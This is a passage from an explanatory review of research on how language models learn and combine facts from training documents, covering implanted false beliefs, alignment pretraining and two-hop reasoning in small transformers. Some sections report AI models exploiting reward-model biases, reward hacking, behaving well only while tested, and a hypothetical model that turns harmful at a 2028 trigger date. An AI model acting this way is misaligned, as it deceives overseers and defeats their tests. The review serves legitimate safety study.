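Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a document is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the model's error on that document would change if the weight changed. Training moves the weights, θ, a small step of size η in the direction that reduces the error. When the model trains on a definition *d*, its error *L* on a related question *q* changes by approximately

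L_q(θ − η∇L_d) − L_q(θ) ≈ −η (∇L_q · ∇L_d).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is large, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition but its answer stays the same.

Suppose a network has only two weights and the learning rate η is 0.1. A definition with the reliable tag and one with the unreliable tag both have the gradient (1, 0), so the model learns them equally fast. The question that matches the reliable definition has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the two gradients is 0.8, so a training step on the definition reduces the error on the question by about 0.08. The question that matches the unreliable definition has the gradient (0.1, 0.995), so its error falls by only about 0.01.

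The researchers measured the gradients for definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The definitions' gradients were more similar to the questions' gradients when the definitions had the reliable tag, as the explanation predicts.

The reason the first stage produces this difference is less clear. The usual training method updates the weights on small random batches of documents, and earlier theoretical work suggests that this favours weights for which different batches have similar gradients. This tendency should weaken as batches get larger. Implicit meta-learning did weaken with larger batches, and it almost disappeared when one batch held nearly all the data. But the model also got worse at everything else, so this result isn't conclusive.

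Alternatively, the model may retrieve the tag when it answers and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states as it processed a question. The classifier could not predict which tag the alias's definition had carried, so the tag more likely affected what the model stored during training.

### How strongly a statement competes with examples

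A model's training data may include a statement about how it should behave and many examples that suggest otherwise. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) measured how much such a statement affects the model's behavior. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which it refused to answer questions about body parts, such as an infected ear, but answered questions about objects, such as a broken chair. They also trained it on statements, each worded in 200 ways, that it should give advice about certain other body parts.

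For each of these body parts, they compared a model trained on the conversations alone (P₁) with one that had also seen the statements (P₂):

effect = log [P₂(advice) / P₂(refusal)] − log [P₁(advice) / P₁(refusal)].

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign of the effect when a statement recommended refusal, so a positive effect always means the model moved in the recommended direction. The average effect was 0.58. They compare this to the probability of giving advice rising from 1% to 3%, but by their formula it would rise only to about 1.8%. Either way, the model would refuse almost every time.

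A second task used short profiles of teachers as training examples. In these, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. The statements contradicted this pattern for countries that had no profiles, for example by claiming that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The effect was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 for the largest, which has several hundred times as many parameters. An effect of 0.52 would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, whereas a model that fully believed the statements should reach about 90%. The effect was larger for Llama 2 7B, at 1.46, which would raise 20% to about 52%.

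A model might simply have learned to associate "Italy" with "female". Meinke and Evans therefore replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words like "men" and "women", which never appeared as answers. The effect for the largest GPT-3 model fell to 0.35. When they trained it on statements about a country's largest cities and asked about the country, the effect was 0.22. Word association can't easily explain these remaining effects, though it may explain part of the original one.

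### Synthetic document finetuning

Meinke and Evans used many wordings of a few short statements. Synthetic document finetuning instead trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to propose types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for individual documents, and then wrote and revised the documents.

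*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. It generated between one and ten documents from each idea.

Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim all the time. One of their 24 false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then measured in three ways how deeply the model believed each claim.

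The first was whether the model used the claim in distant contexts. Without mentioning 450°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The finetuned models usually relied on the false claim unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

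Document variety mattered most for these indirect questions. Models trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked about the claim directly, but much worse when they had to use it elsewhere. Paraphrases had worked to some extent with Pangolin, where the model only had to apply a short description.

These tests don't isolate out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense. The models learned the premise in training, but they could write out their reasoning, and some training documents may have mentioned the consequences.

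The second measure was whether the finetuned models kept to the false claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had contained something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models mostly kept to the claim, and some tried to persuade the other model of it. They also rarely abandoned it when allowed to reason for longer. They were less consistent about the most implausible claims. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text.

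The third measure used the network's internal states. The researchers trained a classifier on these states to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. It mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, they trained classifiers to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. The classifiers may have detected the synthetic documents' unusual style, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

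### Repeating a claim, playing a character and adopting the claim

A finetuned model that says cakes bake at 450°F might only be repeating a sentence or playing a character who believes it. Slocum and colleagues' tests can separate these cases by comparing synthetic documents with other ways of inserting a claim, as the table shows in simplified form.

| What the model does | Answers a direct question with the claim | Uses it in a task that doesn't mention it | Keeps it when told to question its beliefs |
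|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Plays a character who believes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopts the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A method that edits individual facts directly in the network came closest to the first row, often changing one aspect of the claim but leaving related answers unchanged. A model prompted to pretend that the claim was true did well on direct questions but often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models finetuned on synthetic documents usually behaved as in the third row if the claim was plausible.

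Another way to spot a character is to check whether the model says where it got the claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave Qwen3-8B false facts in its prompt. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt, while models finetuned on synthetic documents stated it as their own knowledge. This test is less useful if developers train a model not to mention its source, as the researchers did in one experiment, because the model may only have learned to hide the source.

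They therefore also translated the network's internal states into words to see how often terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false fact. In a model finetuned on one false fact, they were rare for that fact but still appeared for others, so the model hadn't lost all ability to recognise falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some names the researchers had invented. Models finetuned on a single false fact did worse than the original model. What looks like belief in that one fact may therefore partly be a weaker ability to tell fact from fiction in general.

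### Documents that carry a warning

Developers could try to stop a model from adopting a claim by marking it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false.

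This is probably because training still requires the model to predict the rest of the document. The notice doesn't change those words, so the model gets the same practice in producing the claim and its supporting details. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. When they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", their model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" definitions, but the wording made no such difference to questions about that person's attributes.

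The effect was very different when Slocum and colleagues finetuned the model on conversations that each began with an instruction to treat a false account as true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the false claim. This may be because the instruction contained the false account, so the model could get the answers from it without having to store them in its weights.

The apparent authority of a source also mattered little. Replacing fictional experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, did not noticeably change how strongly the model believed the claim. The source did matter in the experiments on tags, and GPT-3 favoured the more reliable of two invented news outlets, but in those experiments other training documents showed which source was right. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no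 such evidence to learn from.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The claims so far mostly concern the outside world, but Marks and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents about AI training, in a study that Slocum and colleagues cite as an application of the method. The documents described a set of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting all but a few of these biases. In tests, it also exploited the remaining ones, which it had encountered only in the documents.

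This is a clear example of a description leading to behavior that no training example had demonstrated. But the descriptions were not the only cause, because training had rewarded the other biases and so had already taught the model to act on what it had read about them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way pretraining data portrays AI has a similar influence. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary data, and another received the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the harmful option in one model's documents and the safe option in the other's.

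To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and a choice between two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the remaining questions tested whether the effect extended to other scenarios.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
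|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about safe AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones and worked better than filtering. Only the good examples carried over to the other scenarios. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents about safe AI often show a system considering the harmful option before rejecting it, while filtered data contains little about such decisions.

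They then gave all four models the same further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about safe AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model trained with documents about harmful AI now also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary-data model. Bad examples in pretraining may have made it easier for later training to target that behaviour. Adding documents about safe AI only near the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

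These results show that descriptions of AI in pretraining can change a model's choices. They are weaker evidence about what it would do in practice, because the models were small and only had to choose between two written answers. The choices also don't show whether the model has adopted the values in the documents or is predicting what an AI character would do. The researchers trained each model only once, and they did not use the reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on.

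Two attempts to prevent emergent misalignment suggest that such documents have limited influence. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about safe AI did not prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to score well without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would not conclude that it was bad in general, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues describe similar explanations in the prompt as among the best known defences, so the same message may work less well when the model has to recall it from training.

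### What a model could learn about its own situation

Situational awareness also depends on a model acting on what it has read in documents. For example, a model that has read about safety tests could behave well only while it is being tested. In experiments, documents about a model's own training have changed how it behaves in tests.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that implicit meta-learning could contribute to this. If models learn more from sources that prove useful, they might come to believe accurate descriptions of their own training more readily than inaccurate ones. The researchers see this as a possible reason to remove information about how developers evaluate and monitor models from the training data. Tice and colleagues also think it may be worth filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, although adding good examples worked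 better than filtering in their tests.

Meinke and Evans describe a more extreme case, in which the pretraining data contains a prediction that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, while all the finetuning examples show a model behaving well in earlier years. If the model gives more weight to the prediction than to the examples, it could pass every test and then turn harmful when the date in its prompt reaches 2028. Meinke and Evans saw no cause for concern at the time, because statements in the training data had little effect on their models and the effect grew only slowly with model size. However, their largest model was GPT-3, and their statements were much less varied than the synthetic documents that later changed models' beliefs.

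Developers can also use synthetic document finetuning to reduce a model's awareness of its situation, for example by making it believe that it is not being tested. This might fail if models learn about the method and start to distrust their training documents. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method before implanting false claims. The model believed the claims as strongly as models that had not been trained on the paraphrases. Putting the blog post in the prompt also made no difference.

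## Training small models from scratch on controlled data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took a model already trained on a large part of the internet and trained it on additional documents. Researchers who train a model from scratch choose all of its training data, so they know which facts the data contains, which facts appear combined in one sentence, and whether a given name ever serves as the bridge between two facts. They can change one of these conditions, train a new model and compare the two.

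### Simple questions about 100,000 invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. One described Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton and studied communications. They trained 12-layer models on all the biographies, finetuned them on questions about some of the people, and tested them on the same kinds of questions about others.

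A model's ability to use facts from its training data depended first on how they were worded. When each person had one biography in a fixed wording, the model correctly answered only 9.7% of the simplest questions. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order, it correctly answered over 96%. Paraphrases had similarly helped with Pangolin.

Even when a model had stored a fact well, it could have trouble retrieving part of it. Some models could state a full date of birth but not the year alone. The biographies gave dates as month, day, year, and these models had apparently learned to produce "1996" after "October 2" rather than directly from Anya's name.

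Allen-Zhu and Li then asked questions that required a small step beyond retrieval. For one set of questions, they gave each of 100 academic subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score, such as 28 for communications and 99 for music. The table shows accuracy after finetuning on data about 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing down the relevant facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
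| Was Anya born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was Anya born later in the year than Sabrina? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is Anya's subject luckier than Sabrina's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The first question in the table only requires a model to sort 12 months into odd and even, but the model was right just 76% of the time with 10,000 people in the finetuning data. On luckiness, accuracy was barely better than guessing, even with 2.5 million training examples in a larger version of the experiment.

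The last column shows that the model had stored everyone's subject and could learn the luckiness ranking from the examples. It failed only when it had to combine the two without first writing the facts down. Even a model that had written them down in half of its training examples scored only 55% on luckiness when it had to answer at once.

As we would expect from the reversal curse, the models could almost never name a person from their details, even when the question listed all six. They improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name. In a test on real text, GPT-4 produced the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 66% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

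### Combining facts long after memorising them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that a small model can learn to combine facts silently if training continues for long enough. They used 2,000 entities, each represented by one token, and linked each of them to others through 20 randomly chosen relations. This gave 40,000 atomic facts. Combined facts followed from the rule

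(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t).

In their example, *h* is Barack, *r₁* is "wife", the bridge entity *b* is Michelle, *r₂* is "year of birth" and *t* is 1964. The model must complete "Barack's wife's year of birth" with 1964 without being given the name Michelle.

The training data contained all the atomic facts, along with combined facts built from only 95% of them. The tests covered new combinations of facts from that 95%, and combinations of facts from the other 5%, which the model had seen only individually.

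After about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer model had fitted the training data but had never answered more than 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. It answered nearly all of them after about 50 times as many steps. Such an improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is known as grokking. But on the other 5% of facts, the model still scored zero after two million steps.

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of combined to atomic facts in the training data, which was 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio had no comparable effect.

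Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything must store the 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 combined ones. A network that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 entries. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay, which keeps weights small, gradually favours the solution that stores less. A higher ratio increases the storage needed for memorising but barely changes the storage needed for the two-step lookup. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as expected from this explanation.

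The researchers also looked for the two lookups inside the network. They replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the finished model, the layers up to the fifth retrieved the bridge entity, and the layers above used it to retrieve the answer. The bridge entity was already present at layer 5 before grokking, but replacing it then had little effect, probably because the model was still answering from memorised combinations.

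This arrangement explains the failure on the remaining 5%. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so it can use a fact only if those layers have their own copy. Storing that copy doesn't reduce the training loss if the fact never comes second in a combined example.

### Comparing facts is easier than chaining them

A network needs only one copy of each fact if it can look up both facts at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. They gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes and again kept some of the facts out of all the training comparisons. After grokking, the model could compare these facts too. It retrieved both values in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones.

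This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could hardly compare subjects. The reason is hard to identify because the experiments differ in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained on the biographies, then finetuned on comparisons with a method that makes limited changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues trained on facts and comparisons together, and continued long after the model had fitted them. Their results at least show that a standard transformer can learn to compare stored facts without writing them out first.

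In a harder version, the training data never gave the values of some entities, only how they compared with others. Suppose the data includes these facts: Ann is younger than Ben, Ben is 30, Carl is 40, and Carl is younger than Dora. It follows that Ann is younger than Dora, although the data includes neither of their ages. The grokked model answered 99.3% of such questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, leading models at the time, had the relevant facts in their prompts and scored at most 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

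The small model had worked out most of the missing values during training. This is a clear case of the gradual consolidation Evans described, because the answer depends on connections among thousands of facts, yet the model needs only two lookups and a comparison to produce it. The match with the large models was less even, since the small model had trained extensively on this one artificial world.

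### Which of the two facts matters

Wang and colleagues tested the model on pairs of facts in which either both had appeared in combined examples or neither had. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added pairs in which only one fact had, and found that learning went through three stages. The model first memorised the training data. It then learned to answer new combinations of facts it had already seen in combined examples. Finally, it learned to start from a fact it had seen only alone, provided that the next fact had appeared in combined examples. It never learned to handle pairs in which the first fact had appeared in combined examples and the second had not.

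*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats this result and explains it. Suppose a model has learned these four facts:

- Ann's mentor is Ben, and Ben's doctor is Cleo. Both facts have also appeared in combined examples with other facts.
- Dan's mentor is Ben, and Ben's lawyer is Eve. The model has seen each of these only alone.

Here, "practised" refers to the first pair and "isolated" to the second. The two pairs give four kinds of question, none of which appears in the training data. The table shows how a standard eight-layer model did in the paper's experiment, which used the same kind of artificial world as before. The last column gives results for a looped model, described below.

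| Question | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ann's mentor's doctor? | Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% |
| Who is Dan's mentor's doctor? | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Who is Ann's mentor's lawyer? | Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Who is Dan's mentor's lawyer? | Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The model succeeds on Dan's mentor's doctor because "Dan's mentor" eventually produces the same internal state as "Ann's mentor". The researchers showed this by taking the layer 5 state for Ben from one context and inserting it into a question that reached Ben in another way. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, states from practised facts became interchangeable, and the model began to answer questions that combined practised facts in new ways. States from isolated facts became interchangeable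 later still, when the model also began to answer questions like the one about Dan's mentor's doctor correctly.

Training on the single fact that Ben's lawyer is Eve never requires the upper layers to look it up. When the model processes "Ben's lawyer", the lower layers retrieve Eve, and the upper layers only have to pass Eve on to the output. When it processes "Ann's mentor's lawyer", the lower layers retrieve only Ben, so the upper layers have to look up his lawyer themselves.

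Several tests support this account. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly, as we would expect if the upper layers just pass the answer on. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. Blocking the upper layers from reading the subject of a single fact did little harm, but blocking them from reading the bridge entity reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. The strongest evidence is that training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, in the form of internal states, substantially raised accuracy on both failing kinds of question.

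The results may also explain why the models Balesni and colleagues tested had so little success combining two invented facts. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace were both isolated, like Dan's mentor and Ben's lawyer. Nadia's favourite programming language was isolated too, but the facts about Scala came from pretraining, where the model may have had to reach them from a description of Scala instead of its name. If this is the reason, large models should do worse at going from a real fact to an invented one than from an invented fact to a real one, which is the only order Balesni and colleagues tested.

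### Running the same layers twice

Looped transformers, the design that Fortune reported for GPT-6 Astra, run the same layers more than once. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the looped model ran its four layers twice. The layers that had learned to look up Ben's lawyer in the first pass could do the same in the second, so the model didn't have to store any fact twice. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between layers helped with isolated facts.

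Looping also brought the network's internal state for Ben much closer to its state when it reads his name. Balesni and colleagues had suspected that a mismatch between such states kept their models from combining two invented facts.

The exact scores in the table are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 80% for questions like Dan's mentor's doctor and 60% for Dan's mentor's lawyer. Deeper looped models did better, while a four-layer one reached only about 10% when both facts were isolated. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, a looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. The researchers took these facts from an unusually well-connected part of the database to get a high ratio of combined to atomic facts.

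### People who appear only in single facts

Most of these experiments used meaningless tokens in place of names. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) returned to biographies in English. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, so they could ask questions such as where Marcus Halloway's friend was born.

They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. The pretraining data contained biographies of everyone, but it contained combined sentences about only one group. Some of these sentences named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others left the name out. The researchers then finetuned the model on two-hop questions about three quarters of that group. The table shows its accuracy on two-hop questions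 about the remaining quarter and about the group without combined sentences.

| Combined sentences in pretraining | People with combined sentences | People without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Friend or enemy named | 2% | 2% |
| Friend or enemy not named | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in English and in database notation | 76% | 1% |

Without any combined sentences, the model answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 86% of those about friends and enemies. The best mixture of combined sentences lowered that 86% to 60%. This weaker recall doesn't explain the model's failure on two-hop questions, because its two-hop accuracy for the second group was still zero in cases where it had answered both single questions correctly.

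The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the combined sentences apparently covered the whole first group, including the people in the test. If the model has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, it can answer the question without knowing who the friend is. The results in the table fit this explanation, since sentences that omitted the name helped and sentences that supplied the bridge entity did not. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations specific to each person, not a general way of combining facts.

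### Whether combined examples are necessary

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in combined sentences during pretraining. This held for all nine mixtures of sentences they tested, and models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all failed without combined sentences. But friendships never crossed between the two groups, so every question about the second group required two isolated facts. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model might have succeeded in an important case the experiments didn't test, where someone from the second group had a friend in the first.

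The looped models are a more direct counterexample because they could combine two isolated facts, as could the standard model that compared values. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) found an exception to the claim even for chains of facts in a standard transformer.

They kept the network the same and showed the model each atomic fact in a second format, with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moves every word one position to the right:

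| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question and answer | Ann | mentor | lawyer | Eve |
| Ordinary single fact | Ben | lawyer | Eve | |
| Shifted single fact | placeholder | Ben | lawyer | Eve |

The shifted fact puts "Ben" at the position where the network has to infer Ben in the two-hop question. The words "lawyer" and "Eve" are in the same positions as in that question. The shifted fact doesn't mention Ann or her mentor, so it adds no combined example.

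With this change, a standard eight-layer model learned to combine two isolated facts, and its accuracy eventually reached 100%. Without the shifted facts, its accuracy stayed near zero. The model also failed when the isolated facts appeared in shifted form but the practised facts didn't, perhaps because the practised facts connect the new format to the combined examples. When the researchers removed all combined examples, the model couldn't combine even the practised facts. Replacing those examples with statements that link each entity to itself, a method similar to Ma and colleagues' remedy for reversal, didn't help.

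This experiment therefore required some combined examples, but the tested facts didn't have to appear in them, which contradicts the general claim. Karmim and colleagues' finding still holds for their biographies, and it is unclear how to apply the placeholder to ordinary text, where words don't have fixed positions. The model reached full accuracy in a small world of 200 entities, but with 2,000 it improved more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would have eventually, but they lacked the computing power to check.

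### Predicting only the answer or every word

Many of these experiments also differ from ordinary language-model training in that the model is trained to predict only the answer at the end of each example, rather than every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this difference matters.

Zhang and Chen built two separate worlds with 500 entities each. The training data contained every atomic fact from both worlds, but examples that combined two facts came only from the first. The models then had to answer two-hop questions about the second world, having seen the two facts behind each answer only separately. An ordinary looped transformer failed with either kind of training, scoring no more than 1.2%. Zhang and Chen think it may have had too few combined examples. They used two or four for each atomic fact in the first world, compared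 with about seven or more in the studies where looped models succeeded.

They therefore designed looped models, called Baton, that convert the bridge entity back into a token embedding between the two passes. The second pass receives "Ben" almost as if the name were in the question, though the model never writes it out. The most successful version also has an extra internal stream for finding the bridge entity. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over six training runs.

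| What the model learns to predict | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 99% | 99% |
| Every token | 78% | 49% |

Final accuracy after training on every token ranged from 14% to 86%, and in all six runs it was lower than after training on answers alone. A simpler version of Baton answered these questions perfectly when trained on answers alone, but never learned to answer them when trained on every token. It had to work out the bridge entity at a position where it also had to predict the next word, which was not the bridge entity. When the researchers stopped training it to predict that word, it learned to answer most of the questions but later lost the ability.

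Most of the decline in the most successful version came from the second lookup. The model hadn't forgotten the facts, since at the end of training it still answered all the single-fact questions about the second world. In nearly all runs, it also still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions, and inserting the correct one by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

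Zhang and Chen suspected that the unpredictable words in the combined examples were causing the decline in accuracy. After "Ann's mentor's", the next word could be "doctor", "lawyer" or any other relation Ben has. A model can lower its error by memorising which of these appeared in the training data. To discourage this memorisation, they trained the model to give all the possible relations equal probability. Accuracy peaked higher but still declined. It stayed at 99% or more only when they also limited training on the combined examples to the answer. It is still unknown why training on the other words damages the second lookup.

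If something similar happens in large models, longer training could weaken their ability to combine facts even while they recall each fact perfectly. Wen and colleagues saw abilities appear and disappear during the pretraining of OLMo 3, but no evidence yet links those changes to this effect. Zhang and Chen's corpus used one sentence pattern, whereas real text gives a model many more ways to learn the same facts.

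### From small models to large ones

The artificial worlds contain far more combined facts per atomic fact than most real collections. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for a well-known set of real two-hop questions, compared with 7.2 in its own experiments. A large model may make up for the shortage in real data by training on the same fact in many other forms. For instance, an article might call Ben "Ann's mentor" in one sentence and mention his lawyer in the next. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in long documents can replace explicit combined sentences.

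The small models are also trained on their whole dataset many more times than large models are. Karmim and colleagues' basic training data had 60 million tokens, and their models processed 39 billion, or about 650 passes. A solution that appears only after so much repetition might never appear in a large model, or the large model's more varied data might make the repetition unnecessary.

Failures in small models are especially hard to generalize to larger ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 was right only 52% of the time when comparing the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910, close to guessing. They took this as a sign that larger models would not easily overcome the problem. But Greenblatt later found that Gemini 3 Pro was far better than GPT-4 at combining real facts. Although his questions were of a different kind, his results show that the failures of small models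 and GPT-4 were poor predictors of what later models could do.

The rule about practised second facts may still hold despite this improvement. Well-known facts probably come second in many sentences, so a large model could follow the same rule as the small ones and still answer most questions about famous people. Experiments on small models can't determine whether it does, because that depends on the large model's training data and how its layers use that data.

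## Testing large models as they are and tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also test a large model by asking it about real facts, without training it further. They don't control what the model has read, so they need to check that it knows the separate facts and that it couldn't have found the answer without combining them. If they have access to the training data, they can estimate which documents an answer depended on.

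### The compositionality gap

A model may fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the two facts. The compositionality gap excludes such cases. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 two-hop questions, along with the two single-fact questions behind each. In 80 cases, the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. It gets 48 of those 80 two-hop questions right and 32 wrong, so the gap is 32/80, or 40%. If it also gets 5 of the other 20 right, perhaps by guessing, its overall two-hop accuracy rises from 48% to 53%, but the gap stays the same.

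Press and colleagues introduced the measure by testing GPT-3 models, which consistently failed to combine encyclopedic facts, including facts about celebrities, that they could recall separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap persisted in later models. They used 100 examples of each of four tasks. Two tasks required recalling facts, such as the capital of the country where a park is. The other two were translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

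| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% falling to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% falling to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Written reasoning didn't remove the gap either, so the lack of written steps can't explain all of the failures.

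*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters recalled at least 19 of 20 facts for each hop, but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. They often made the typical error of stopping at the bridge entity. For example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they answered "Denmark".

One of the 20 questions linked the Eiffel Tower to France, and France to Paris. A model could answer it correctly without identifying France, because the tower is in Paris. The compositionality gap counts such an answer as a success, so it can make a model look better at combining facts than it is.

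### Removing the shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove questions that a model could answer this way. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States. But a model might give that answer because her name often appears near "United States" in its training data, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries.

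To rule out the first possibility, the researchers had to check whether the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data. Most developers don't publish their data, so the researchers instead searched six public text collections containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped a question if any document contained both the subject and the answer, under any of their known names. They also dropped questions in which the subject's name gives away the country, as "University of Washington" does. This left 7,232 questions.

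To catch guesses, the researchers asked each question again without the subject, for instance by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics "in the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model. They told the models to write only the missing words, and discarded correct answers if the model had named the bridge entity first or listed several candidates.

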